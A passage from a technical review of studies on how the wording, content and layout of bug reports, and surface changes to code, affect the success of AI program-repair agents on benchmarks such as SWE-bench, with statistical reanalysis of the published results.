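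For bug fixes, the change of style makes no difference on average, with changes from −1.6 to +0.9 points across the four models. For feature requests, the average change is −1.8 points, with a range from −3.9 to +0.7. None of the eight contrasts is significant after Holm correction, which compares the smallest of *m* *p*-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on.

Most of the total fall of about 10 points on bug fixes comes from the last step, removing the desired behaviour, which lowers the resolution rate significantly for all four models. Kim and colleagues also tested this field in other combinations, using five pairs of versions that differ only in whether they include it. Adding it raised the rate by 6.4 to 10.4 points in all ten comparisons with the two DeepSeek models, and seven of those differences remain significant after correction.

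The other three fields matter much less. Removing one of them makes a significant difference in only one case, where MiMo V2.5 improves without the environment field. Length doesn't explain the pattern. Models score 3.8 to 6.1 points higher with a bug report that contains the problem and the desired behaviour than with one that contains the problem and the additional information.

Some of the 8 points probably reflect facts that no agent could have worked out, such as who gets the extra cent. The experiment doesn't separate these cases from cases where the agent could have found the intended behaviour in the repository.

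For feature requests, the most useful extra field is the motivation, which explains why the user wants the feature. Removing it lowers scores by 3.4 points on average, though the drop is significant on its own only for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Scores fall by about 4.5 points in total, including 1.8 at the first step, where only the style changes. By the point estimates, style accounts for two fifths of the loss on feature requests and none of the loss on bug fixes, so the claim that style hardly matters is less secure for feature requests.

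### How large an effect of style could have gone unnoticed

The table gives the 95% intervals for the effect of style with the two DeepSeek models. The last column roughly estimates, from the width of each interval, the smallest effect that a single test would have an 80% chance of detecting. That effect is about 2.8 standard errors, and a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide.

| Contrast | Estimated effect of style | 95% interval | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
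|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes, V4 Pro | −1.6 | −4.3 to +1.1 | 3.9 points |
| Bug fixes, V4 Flash | −1.6 | −5.2 to +2.5 | 5.5 points |
| Feature requests, V4 Pro | −2.1 | −8.8 to +3.6 | 8.9 points |
| Feature requests, V4 Flash | +1.6 | −2.6 to +5.4 | 5.7 points |

Correcting for eight tests raises the figures in the last column by about a quarter for the first contrast to reach significance. Only the last row rules out a loss of 3 points, which could matter to a user. Both bug-fix intervals exclude a loss as large as the 8 points from removing the desired behaviour, but the interval for V4 Pro on feature requests does not.

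These estimates differ from the averages given earlier because they require at least two successes in three runs. For V4 Flash on bug fixes, the average rate rises by 0.2 points after restyling, but the estimate under this rule is a loss of 1.6 points. The rule can also understate the damage on tasks that the agent usually solves. If a new wording lowers the chance of success from 95% to 80%, the chance of at least two successes in three runs falls only from 99% to 90%.

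An average over all four models would be more precise than any one row, but less precise than an average over four independent experiments, because the models attempted the same rewritten texts. The contrasts are also net changes, so losses on some tasks may have cancelled gains on others. Each task has only one rewording that keeps all the fields, so the experiment provides little evidence about the worst wording a user might choose.

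The restyling also changed some features of the requests more than others. Kim and colleagues showed annotators pairs of requests, one restyled and one not, without telling them which was which. The annotators found the restyled request closer to a command in 97% of their judgements, more casual in 82%, and more confident in only 61.5%. In 69%, they saw no difference in perspective. The null result therefore applies mainly to casual commands and formal statements, and is much weaker evidence about hedged reports or reports written in the first person.

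The design also leaves out a fourth combination, a formal report with little information. It therefore compares styles only in complete reports, where an unclear sentence may do little harm because another field repeats the point. Style might matter more in a one-line request, which has no other fields. Most of the real requests in SWE-chat consist of the problem statement alone.

The most important limit is that the rewriting left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. An agent can search for `split_invoice` equally well with either version of the invented report. RealSWE doesn't test how well the agent would find the function if the user wrote "the bill splitter" instead. The agent also still had any list of function names that SWE-Bench Pro supplies, even with the shortest requests.

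An older experiment in which a model wrote programs suggests that this difference between ordinary words and names can matter. In *Exploring the Robustness of Large Language Models for Solving Programming Problems*, Shirafuji, Watanobe and colleagues (2023) took 40 introductory Python problems from an online judge, a site that runs submitted programs against hidden tests. They replaced ordinary words in the problem descriptions with synonyms, such as "compute" for "calculate", and had OpenAI's Codex model write 100 programs for each version.

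| Replacement | Problems containing the word | Solved, original | Solved, replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| "print" → "output" | 12 | 74.1% | 74.6% |
| "calculate" → "compute" | 8 | 56.4% | 57.6% |
| "integer" → "number" | 7 | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| "read" → "receive" | 6 | 67.8% | 66.3% |
| "ascending" → "increasing" | 2 | 70.5% | 73.0% |
| "convert" → "parse" | 2 | 59.0% | 58.5% |

None of the differences is significant. Those in the last two rows couldn't have been, because the test the researchers used can't give a *p*-value below 0.5 with only two problems. The changes are also small, between −1.5 and +2.5 points.

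Changing the variable names in the descriptions had a much larger effect, although the problems stayed the same. When Shirafuji and colleagues replaced the names with long random identifiers, the share of correct programs fell from 54.9% to 34.0%. Swapping names, so that H stood for the width and W for the height, lowered it from 52.0% to 32.8%. Even using the neutral names a, b and c lowered it from 54.6% to 42.0%. All three drops are significant.

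These figures don't carry over to repair agents. Codex had no existing code to consult, whereas a repair agent can usually look up a name from the bug report in the repository. Swapped names would also confuse human readers. Still, the contrast is a good reason to test names and ordinary prose separately, and RealSWE covers only the prose.

The best of the seven models resolved just over half of the original tasks. Kim and colleagues note that they did not test GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 or Kimi K3, which were among the leading systems at the time. A stronger model might infer the desired behaviour from the surrounding code more often, and so lose less than 8 points when the issue description omits it.

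### Keeping the report and changing the surface of the code

The reverse experiment leaves the description alone and rewrites the code so that it looks different but behaves the same. For the invented bug, the rewritten function might be:

```
def split_invoice(total, n):
    portion = total // n
    if False:
        unused = 0
    return [portion] * n
```

The altered code still returns 333 three times, so the correct fix is essentially the same. The new variable name and the block that never runs should not affect a tool that follows what the code does.

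In *HEJ-Robust*, Rabbi and Yang (2026) applied eight such changes to 164 short Java programs with hand-planted bugs. They tested five models from the PLBART and CodeT5 families, all of which other researchers had already trained to repair code. Each model proposed ten patches per bug, and the bug counted as fixed if at least one patch passed the tests. Giving one local variable a new, natural-sounding name had the largest effect. Rabbi and Yang report that it lowered the pass rate by a relative 50.5% to 57.3%.

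The published rates appear to contain an arithmetic error. One of the eight changes applied to only seven bugs, so the possible rates are multiples of one seventh, but the paper gives 12.5%, 22.22% and 30%. These equal 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which is what results from dividing the number of fixed bugs by the total plus that number. The rates for local variables, which come from 100 bugs, match the same formula:

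| Model | Published pass rate, before and after renaming | Bugs fixed out of 100, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| PLBART base | 14.53%, 6.54% | 17, 7 |
| PLBART large | 21.88%, 9.91% | 28, 11 |
| CodeT5 small | 19.35%, 8.26% | 24, 9 |
| CodeT5 base | 24.81%, 12.28% | 33, 14 |
| CodeT5 large | 23.66%, 11.50% | 31, 13 |

On this reading the true drop is slightly larger, at 58% to 63%, or 10 to 19 percentage points. The cause is less clear. Rabbi and Yang suggest that the models rely on naming patterns learned in training. If so, renaming a parameter should also reduce the number of fixed bugs, but by the same recalculation that number changes by no more than three in either direction, out of about 160. Something specific to the local variables, or to how the programs were prepared, may contribute.

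The try-catch change does not strictly preserve behaviour either. In the paper's example, the inserted block catches and ignores any exception, so a program that used to stop with an error would carry on. Drops under that change may therefore be partly due to altered behaviour.

HEJ-Robust provides no direct evidence about issue descriptions, because its models receive only code. The models are also small and cannot run anything or look around a project. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested full repair agents on 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-Bench Pro. It ran four models in two scaffolds on each benchmark, for a total of 16 configurations. A program produced 20 altered copies of each repository by applying three of 14 transformations at random places, always including the files that the developers' fix had changed. To check the transformations,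 the researchers applied each one throughout three projects and ran between 10,000 and 20,000 tests per project. Every test gave the same result as before.

The agents attempted each original task 20 times and each altered copy once. Mahmud and colleagues justify the single attempt with a calculation that applies equally to paraphrases. Let σ² be the variance in the chance of success between altered versions, and ν the average variance between runs on one version. If the budget is *R* runs in total, with *K* runs per version, the variance of the estimated average is

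$$\text{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{K\sigma^2 + \nu}{R}$$

For a fixed total number of runs, the standard error is smallest when each version is run once (*K* = 1). Suppose the average chance of success is 80% and σ² is 0.02, so ν is 0.14. Twenty versions run once each give a standard error of 8.9 points, while five versions run four times each give 10.5 points. A researcher who wants the average effect of rewording should therefore use the runs to test more paraphrases instead of repeating a few. Repeated runs are still necessary to identify a particular wording that causes failures.

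The resolution rate fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, by at most 6.7 points. The 95% interval excluded zero in six configurations, compared with about one expected by chance if the alterations had no effect. The effect was very uneven across tasks, with three tasks accounting for roughly two thirds of the 6.7-point drop for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. The intervals treat the selected tasks as fixed and reflect only the variation between runs, so a different set of 26 tasks might give a quite different average.

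Costs rose more consistently than failures. In all eight configurations, successful runs cost more on the altered versions of the SWE-bench Verified tasks than on the originals, by 4% to 23%. An agent may be able to work through unfamiliar-looking code by reading more of it.

Mahmud and colleagues did not change the issue text, but two of their transformations depend on it. A language model extracts method names and quoted strings from the issue, and the program inserts them in dead code elsewhere in the repository. For the invented report, it might add a method called `split_invoice`, whose body never runs, to a class in `reminders.py`. A search for the name from the report would then find two definitions. If each altered copy gets three transformations drawn from 14, about 40% of the copies would include at least one of these two, provided the issue contains suitable words.

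In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 searched for a keyword from the issue and was misled by several planted strings. Another transformation splits a string into two joined pieces, so a search for the full text no longer finds it. The experiment therefore disrupts the link between the report's words and the code, which RealSWE was designed to protect. It doesn't show how much of the drop comes from this disruption, because each altered copy combines several transformations and the results are averaged over all of them.

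Some agents detected the odd code. MiniMax M2.5 checked one project's commit history, found that the latest commit had introduced the code, and reverted it before making its final changes. Agents did this often when early versions contained too many decoys, so the researchers limited each of the two decoy transformations to ten files that the fix had not changed.

The choice of scaffold made a considerable difference. Mini-swe-agent keeps one continuous record of the model's work, while the other scaffold, OpenCode, adds specialized tools and can hand parts of the task to subagents. The average drops were smaller with mini-swe-agent:

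| Tasks | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.3 points | 1.9 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 1.9 points | 3.7 points |

Models varied widely around these averages. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with mini-swe-agent and 5.5 with OpenCode, while MiniMax M2.5 lost 2.7 and 0.5. The 6.7-point drop, the largest in the study, occurred with mini-swe-agent, the simpler scaffold. So a model's robustness in one scaffold is a poor predictor of its robustness in another, at least for changes to code. Kim and colleagues used only mini-swe-agent, and the small average effects of style they found may not hold for the same models in a scaffold like OpenCode. There, a main agent may restate the user's request before passing it to a subagent.

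## Experiments that remove parts of the report

In RealSWE, deleting the desired behaviour lowered success far more than changing the style did. Two studies from July 2026 examine more kinds of content, first with a regression on unaltered reports and then by deleting text. Both find that suggested fixes in a report are associated with success. One study's findings on expected behaviour conflict with RealSWE's, and the other's findings on style seem to conflict with them.

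### Which contents go with success

Bruno and colleagues ran mini-swe-agent three times on each of their 441 annotated bug reports with each of three models, GPT-5-mini, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, for 3,969 runs in total. They used a mixed-effects regression to estimate how the odds of success differ between reports with and without each kind of content. The regression adjusts for the model, the report's length, whether it contains code, the size of the developers' fix and the estimated difficulty of the task.

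In *What Makes a Good Bug Report for an AI Agent?*, Khatib, Mathews and colleagues (2026) related 27 features of a report to the success of 87 repair agents on 433 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The effect sizes given here for this study are second-hand, taken from a 2026 blog post with the same main title. The table shows odds ratios with 95% intervals.

| Feature of the report | Bruno and colleagues | Khatib and colleagues, from the blog post |
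|---|---|---|
| Suggested fix | As code 3.97 (1.21–13.01); in words 3.16 (1.41–7.07) | 3.61 (2.01–6.47) |
| Faulty file named | 2.75 (0.66–11.52) | 2.33 (1.18–4.60) |
| Reproduction | Steps 1.89 (0.70–5.12) | Script 2.52 (1.41–4.51) |
| Code | Any snippet 0.97 (0.33–2.89) | Source code from the repository 2.82 (1.23–6.44) |
| Expected behaviour | 1.18 (0.60–2.30) | |
| Length, per standard deviation | 0.64 (0.43–0.94) | 0.49 (0.35–0.68) |

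An odds ratio of 3.97 would raise the chance of solving an issue from 50% to 80%. Bruno and colleagues' intervals are wide partly because few reports name a file or suggest a fix as code.

The two regressions agree well, but they aren't independent. Both samples come from the same 500 tasks, so they share at least 374 reports. Using 87 agents doesn't reduce this overlap, because the number of different reports is still 433. Bruno and colleagues also cite a study by Meng and colleagues, in which a language model scored the quality of SWE-bench Verified issues. In that study too, information about the solution and the location was most strongly related to success.

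Reports that link to other material had about half the odds of success (odds ratio 0.49). Bruno and colleagues searched the logs of all 8,649 runs in their study and found only one in which the agent opened a resource cited in the issue. Reports with links may therefore have important details in material the agents didn't open.

Clear prose seems to matter little. Khatib and colleagues measured readability with SMOG, an index that estimates how much schooling a reader needs to understand a text. According to the blog post, reports with harder prose had somewhat higher odds of success (an odds ratio of 1.55 per standard deviation).

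The blog post also concludes that report quality matters about three times as much as the choice of agent, because the variance was 5.98 between issues and 1.99 between agents. That doesn't follow, since the variance between issues is what remains after the regression accounts for the reports' features, and it probably reflects mostly how hard the bugs are.

### Deleting content from 65 complete reports

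Reports that suggest a fix may simply describe easier bugs. To rule this out, Bruno and colleagues deleted parts of the reports while keeping the bug the same. They selected the 65 reports that contained a summary, the observed behaviour, behavioural context (reproduction steps and expected behaviour), localization cues, and a suggested fix. They then removed any text that fit none of their content categories and used the cleaned reports as the baseline.

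Seven further versions of each report leave out one or more groups. Deletion can break the remaining sentences. In one report, "this line" no longer referred to anything once the faulty line was gone. Two of the researchers read all 520 texts and repaired them where necessary. Each of three models ran three times on each text, for a total of 4,680 runs. The odds ratios compare each version with the cleaned report.

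| Removed | All models (95% interval) | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 1.15 (0.78–1.72) | 1.06 | 1.70 | 0.85 |
| Observed behaviour | 0.87 (0.59–1.29) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Reproduction steps and expected behaviour | 0.82 (0.56–1.21) | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Localization cues | 0.78 (0.53–1.14) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Suggested fixes | 0.65 (0.45–0.95) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
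| Localization cues and suggested fixes | 0.42 (0.29–0.61) | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| All but the summary and observed behaviour | 0.38 (0.27–0.56) | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.14 |

Issues varied greatly in difficulty, so the average losses are smaller than the odds ratios may suggest. The agents succeeded in about 65% of all runs. If they resolve 65% of the cleaned reports, an odds ratio of 0.65 corresponds to a drop of roughly 3 to 6 percentage points, and 0.42 to a drop of roughly 6 to 12, given the spread in difficulty that Bruno and colleagues estimated.

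The result for suggested fixes alone has a *p*-value of 0.027, which would not be significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for seven comparisons. The losses in the last two rows would clearly remain significant. Bruno and colleagues conclude that localization cues become critical once the suggested fixes are missing, but the results are also consistent with each deletion having the same effect with or without the other. In that case, the combined odds ratio would be 0.78 × 0.65, or 0.51, which lies within the interval around 0.42.

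Two of the researchers also compared each of the 114 suggested fixes in the full set of reports with the developers' patch. They judged that 68 describe the complete solution, 29 describe part of it, 13 propose an alternative and 4 are misleading. In the deletion experiment, removing a complete fix lowered success by 11%, while removing a partial one made no difference, so suggested fixes seem to help mainly when they describe the complete solution.

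### Deletions and layout changes on SWE-Bench Pro

For their second analysis, Khatib and colleagues made 17 changes to the problem statements in SWE-Bench Pro. Some delete or isolate content. Others alter only the layout, by removing section headings or turning a list into running text. According to the blog post, the experiment covered 283 bug fixes, and two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, attempted each version three times with a limit of 50 turns per run.

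| Change | Drop for Qwen, in points | Drop for Gemma, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Remove requirements | 64.6 | 55.4 |
| Remove references to files | 39.5 | 28.6 |
| Remove headings | 30.4 | 9.6 |
| Flatten lists | 26.6 | 10.8 |

The drops are much larger than those in the other experiments, which may be partly due to the choice of baseline. The blog post gives the full report a score of 100%, counting a task as solved if at least one of three runs solves it. Neither model could plausibly solve every SWE-Bench Pro task, so the comparison probably includes only tasks that the model had already solved with the full report. If so, some of the drop would occur even with the text unchanged. A model that solves a task one time in three has a 30% chance of failing all three new attempts, and Qwen's entire drop from missing headings is 30.4 points.

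The differences between the rows are more informative, because chance should lower all of a model's scores by about the same amount. If none of the changes helps the model, chance can account for at most the smallest drop in each column. After subtracting that drop, removing file references lowers the score by at least 12.9 points for Qwen and 19.0 for Gemma, and removing requirements lowers it by at least 38.0 and 45.8 points, respectively. Sampling error makes these bounds approximate, but they support the conclusion that both models depend on localization cues and on a statement of what the code should do.

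Khatib and colleagues call the second kind of content expected behaviour, and the blog post calls it requirements. The two are probably the same, because the requirements that Deng and colleagues added to the SWE-Bench Pro tasks specify the expected behaviour.

Khatib and colleagues also found that the two models failed in different ways when information was missing. Qwen searched more widely and could run out of turns, while Gemma settled early on a plausible interpretation and wrote a patch for it. If the `split_invoice` report omitted the rule about the extra cent, an agent like Qwen might keep looking for a rounding convention elsewhere in the billing code, while an agent like Gemma might give the cent to the last payer and stop. Both would fail the hidden test, but raising the turn limit could help only the agent that was still searching.

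### Two results on expected behaviour

Bruno and colleagues found no significant loss when they removed reproduction steps and expected behaviour together, whereas the agents in RealSWE scored 8 points lower when the desired behaviour was removed. The suggested fixes in Bruno's reports may have made up for the missing text. Suppose the `split_invoice` report also included the suggestion "add `total % n` to the first share", where `%` gives the remainder of a division. An agent could then work out who gets the extra cent even without the sentence about expected behaviour. Bruno and colleagues interpret their result similarly, saying that agents can manage without behavioural context as long as other cues remain.

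Their data allow a test of whether the suggested fixes compensated for the missing behavioural context. The last two versions in their table both lack localization cues and suggested fixes, and differ only in whether they keep the behavioural context. Removing it lowers the odds ratio from 0.42 to 0.38, a further factor of about 0.9. Removing the same text while the fixes and cues were still present gave a factor of 0.82. If the fixes had been compensating for the missing context, removing the context should have done much more harm once the fixes were gone.

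The test isn't conclusive with only 65 reports. The factor of 0.9 has a rough 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.3, and it averages over models that differed, with about 1.2 for GPT-5-mini and 0.6 for MiniMax M2.5. An 8-point loss like RealSWE's would correspond to a factor of about 0.6 or lower, if the tasks vary as much in difficulty. A loss that large is therefore unlikely but possible in Bruno's reports.

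It would also help to know where suggested fixes went in RealSWE, since Kim and colleagues have no field for them. A suggested fix could go under additional information, but "give the first payer the extra cent" is also a statement of desired behaviour. The definitions of the fields don't settle the matter, and the answer changes what the 8 points mean:

| Field that contains the fix | Consequence |
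|---|---|
| Additional information | The fix is already gone when the desired behaviour is removed, so the agent cannot use it to fill the gap |
| Desired behaviour | The 8-point loss includes the loss of the fix |
| Problem | The fix remains in every version, as it did in Bruno's comparison, and cannot explain the disagreement |

In RealSWE, adding the additional information to a bug report that contains only the problem raises the resolution rate by about 3 points on average. The field therefore contains something useful, but this result doesn't show whether that is suggested fixes or other details. A researcher could check directly by comparing the fields with Bruno's character-level labels, which cover every task in SWE-bench Verified.

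The choice of benchmark may be a better explanation. Bruno and colleagues used only SWE-bench Verified, from which OpenAI's reviewers had tried to exclude unclear issues. In the issues that remain, the observed behaviour often implies the expected one. If a program rejects a valid file with an error, for example, the agent can infer that the program should accept it. RealSWE also includes tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and many of their requirements probably ended up in the desired-behaviour field. Removing that field would then delete details that the tests check and that the agent may have no other way of knowing.

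This fits the very large drop that Khatib and colleagues found on SWE-Bench Pro. It also implies that most of RealSWE's 8-point loss should come from the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which could be checked by reporting results for the two benchmarks separately.

### Layout and style

The layout results seem to conflict with RealSWE, where a change of style made no significant difference. Style and layout can vary separately, since a casual request can still have headings. But the bug reports that Kim and colleagues restyled had also lost their template headings, and the average resolution rate stayed the same.

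If the 100% baseline does come from selecting solved tasks, much of the conflict disappears. Gemma's two layout drops are about 10 points each, which is what chance alone would produce if Gemma solved these tasks slightly more than half the time. Qwen's larger drops could mean that it relies more on layout or that its results vary more between runs. To tell which, the researchers would need to run the models on the full report three more times, using the same tasks, and subtract the drop from those runs as well.

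A real effect on Qwen would still be compatible with RealSWE's result. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiMo V2.5 Pro, two of the models that attempted the restyled requests, have around a trillion parameters, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has about 35 billion and may keep track of a long text less well. Khatib and colleagues also allowed half as many turns as Kim and colleagues. The type of text may matter too. A requirements list might include three rules: the shares must add up to the total, the first share must carry the extra cents, and zero payers must raise an error. When such a list becomes one paragraph, a model can overlook a rule, and missing one is enough to fail the task. Headings from an issue template carry less information, and removing them may do less harm.

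Without the repeated baseline, the published drops don't establish the blog post's conclusion that agents parse structure as well as semantics.

### What it means to use a true cue

A developer who is told that the fault is in `split_invoice` will open that function first. An agent that does the same is using correct information, and a lower score when the name is removed from the report doesn't show that it would misread the function once it got there. Only a report that names the wrong function can show whether the agent checks the name against the code.

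An agent can in principle find a bug's location from the repository, unlike a rule that only the reporter knows. An agent that fails without a localization cue therefore has a real weakness, though perhaps in searching code rather than analysing it.

Agents in Bruno's experiment seemed to try to make up for missing cues by exploring more. Without localization cues and suggested fixes, the number of steps rose by 15% for GPT-5-mini, 7% for Gemini 3 Flash and 23% for MiniMax M2.5. The average cost per attempt rose by 15%, 3% and 39% respectively, even though the reports were shorter.

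A run that needs extra steps can fail if the scaffold cuts it short. Bruno and colleagues set a limit of 75 steps, and 820 of the 3,068 unsuccessful runs in their study ended at that limit. The measured value of a localization cue therefore depends partly on the limit. With more steps, some agents might find the code without the cue, so the cue would save money but not change the result.

### Asking for the missing information

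If a report lacks something only the reporter knows, the agent can ask. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps on the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o shortened each issue, with instructions to keep specific terms but reduce the detail. Each of six models then worked with the original issue, with the shortened issue and no way to ask questions, and with the shortened issue and a simulated reporter. GPT-4o also played the reporter, with instructions to answer only from the original issue and otherwise to say that it didn't have the information.

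Every model resolved significantly more shortened issues when it could ask questions, with relative gains of up to 74%, but still did significantly worse than with the original issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its resolution rate on the originals, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 reached up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 3.1 70B 54%. The shortened issues left out more than naturally vague ones do, which more often keep code snippets, error messages and file references. Gains on real reports may therefore be smaller.

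The simulated reporter had an unrealistic advantage because it also had information about which files needed to change. The table shows issues in which the agent obtained a file path separately from the other issues, and the last column combines the two groups.

| Model | Issues where it got a path | Resolved without a path | Resolved with a path | Resolved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.2% | 60.8% | 67.2% | 61.6% |
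| Qwen 3 Coder | 18.6% | 55.4% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 9.0% | 37.9% | 59.5% | 39.9% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 24.7% | 24.8% | 36.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 30.7% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 7.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30.3% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the paths can explain little of the benefit, since its rate is almost the same without those issues. They may explain much more for DeepSeek-V2. The comparison is only suggestive, because the agents chose when to ask for a path and may have asked on different kinds of issues. Qwen 3 Coder often ignored the path it received and explored the repository until it found the same location again, which took up turns it could have used to ask about the requirements.

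A larger practical problem is that the models rarely asked anything unless the prompt required it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested separately whether models could tell a shortened issue from a complete one. Only Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 did well, with accuracies of 89% and 84%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at this. An agent also has to recognize which questions are worth asking, because one that asks about every report would be tiresome to use. For the plain-language `split_invoice` report, the agent can find the function by itself but should ask who pays the extra cent.

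### Refining the report automatically

When the missing information is in the repository, a tool can add it to the report before the repair begins. Caumartin and Melo improved bug localization by extracting and rearranging what a report already contained. Al Fahim, Rafi and colleagues (2026) go further in *Bug Report Specification Refinement with Trajectory Guidance for Automated Program Repair*. Their method, TrajSpec, writes a new report in four steps.

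1. An agent attempts the bug using the original report and the unrepaired repository. TrajSpec discards any patch and keeps the log of what the agent searched for, read and concluded.
2. A model extracts the cause of the failure, the required behaviour and the parts of the code involved. It links each general claim to the observations that support it.
3. It drafts a refined report from this material.
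4. A review compares the draft with the repository, removes unsupported claims, corrects doubtful ones and adds omitted details.

The repair agent then starts over with the refined report. In one example, the astronomy library Astropy rejected lowercase commands when reading files in a plot-data format. The original report mentions only the commands. The refined report adds that the same code recognizes the missing-value marker "NO" only in capitals. The developers' fix changed both places, so an agent that repaired only the reported symptom would have produced an incomplete patch.

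| Repair system | Tasks from SWE-bench Lite | Original reports | Refined reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent with GPT-5-mini | 300 | 41.0% | 59.7% |
| mini-swe-agent with MiniMax M2.5 | 300 | 54.7% | 64.3% |
| Agentless | 100 | 41.0% | 71.0% |
| AutoCodeRover | 100 | 47.0% | 72.0% |

The refined reports contain the kinds of content that Bruno and colleagues found most useful, including the location of the fault and often a strong indication of the fix. TrajSpec produces these reports without access to the developers' patch or the test results. For GPT-5-mini, the gain is 56 tasks. The agents could apparently find the missing information for those tasks in the repository, or at least infer it, so the original failures weren't all due to facts that only the reporter knew.

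Part of the gain could come from the model remembering a fix from its training data and writing it into the refined report, or from the extra computation, since the refined condition includes an entire earlier run. When the final review, which checks the draft against the code, is removed but the earlier run is kept, GPT-5-mini's rate falls from 59.7% to 48.0%. The first run and the rewriting therefore account for about 7 of the 19 points gained, and the other 12 depend on the final review.

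That check also matters outside benchmarks, where a person may receive the refined report. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI use in open-source bug reporting, found that AI-assisted reproduction and diagnosis were associated with more valid reports. But maintainers rejected 23.5% of the AI-generated reproductions, compared with 5.1% of the others. They also challenged technical claims more often when an AI had written them. For example, some reports said that a function wrongly accepted invalid input, even though its documentation did not promise to reject it.

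## Experiments with false or contradictory reports

A false report can show whether a tool follows the code or the text. Given the version of the `split_invoice` report that wrongly places the bug in the tax module, a tool that follows the code still repairs `split_invoice`, while one that follows the text edits the tax module and fails the hidden test. Neutral rewording can't fully distinguish the two, because both can give the right answer.

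Opening the tax module first is reasonable, since a careful developer might do the same before testing the claim and dropping it. But running the program can only refute claims about the bug's cause, not claims about the intended behavior. If the report wrongly says that the last payer should get the extra cent, the code contains no evidence against it.

### Wrong locations from localization tools

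The largest relevant experiment used wrong suggestions about a bug's location, which came from software instead of a reporter. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) ran three models in mini-swe-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and on 854 Java bugs from Defects4J, where the agent starts from a failing test. Each model attempted each bug once without help and once with the output of each of three localization methods, listed in the prompt as suspicious locations. The prompt also kept the original issue or test information, and the agent could still search the whole repository.

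Shi and colleagues call a list completely misleading if it contains none of the files that the developers changed. They check whether the first program file the agent opens is on the list, and if so, whether the agent later opens or edits a correct file. The table adds up their counts for the three methods used on each benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Completely misleading lists | Agent started from a listed file | Of these, later reached a correct file |
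|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 88 | 86 (98%) | 66 (77%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 113 | 96 (85%) | 89 (93%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 133 | 108 (81%) | 61 (56%) |
| Defects4J, GPT-5.6 Luna | 419 | 346 (83%) | 306 (88%) |
| Defects4J, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 430 | 294 (68%) | 274 (93%) |
| Defects4J, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 482 | 456 (95%) | 192 (42%) |

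Across the 18 combinations of model and method, between 34.5% and 100% of cases started from a wrong file, and between 34.8% and 95.9% of those later reached a correct one. The model seems to affect this recovery rate more than the method does, since the three lowest rates on Defects4J are all from Gemini.

The lists did not cause all of these wrong starts. Without guidance, the agents' first look included a file from the list for 69% to 95% of all bugs, depending on the combination. Most of those lists were correct, so the figure for misleading lists could be lower. But a localization tool and an agent may well make the same wrong guess when they read the same issue.

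Low recovery rates also overstate the harm. When SoapFL guided Gemini on Defects4J, Gemini started from a wrong file and never reached a correct one in 104 runs. Across all 854 bugs, however, the number of runs that missed the correct files rose only from about 97 without guidance to about 110 with it. Gemini would probably have missed the right file for some of the 104 bugs anyway, although correct lists may also have helped it find the right file in other runs, which would hide some of the harm.

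### How many runs still pass

Reaching the right file doesn't guarantee a correct patch. The broadest evidence on test results covers bugs for which the list contained no correct location. This group is larger than the completely misleading one, because a list can name the right file but the wrong function. Adding up the published results for all 18 combinations gives these success rates:

| Localization result | Attempts with guidance | Solved without guidance | Solved with guidance |
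|---|---|---|---|
| No correct location on the list | 3,266 | 58.2% | 53.9% |
| First location correct | 7,673 | about 0.3 points higher than with guidance | |

Wrong guidance therefore lowered scores by about 4 points, while a correct first suggestion did not raise them. This estimate is rough because each agent attempted each bug only once per condition. The three methods also share the same unguided run, so an agent's luck in that run can be counted three times. The effect varied from a loss of 12.3 points for GPT-5.6 Luna with the OrcaLoca method to a gain of 1.5 points for the same model with FlexFL.

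Shi and colleagues also read 40 runs in which every suggested location was wrong, and 22 of these passed the tests. In 23 runs the agent made its main edit in the suggested code, and 9 of these passed (39%). In the other 17 it made its main edit elsewhere, and 13 passed (76%). Leaving the suggested code may explain the higher pass rate, but agents may also find it easier to leave when the bug is easy to understand.

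The nine passes in the "wrong" place need another explanation. The study counts a location as wrong if the developers' patch didn't change it, but there may be more than one place to fix a bug. When a model produced at least two successful patches for the same bug, the patches changed different files in 11.6% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 9.9% on Defects4J. In the billing program, for example, the code that calls `split_invoice` could add the missing cent, and a test that checks only the printed bill would accept that. So some of the guidance that the study classes as misleading was usable.

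### What lets an agent recover

In the manually read runs, agents recovered from wrong suggestions by tracing function calls, finding evidence against the suggested explanation, or returning to clues in the original issue. In one bug from the Java testing library Mockito, the agent followed the calls from the suggested code to the code that performed the assignment.

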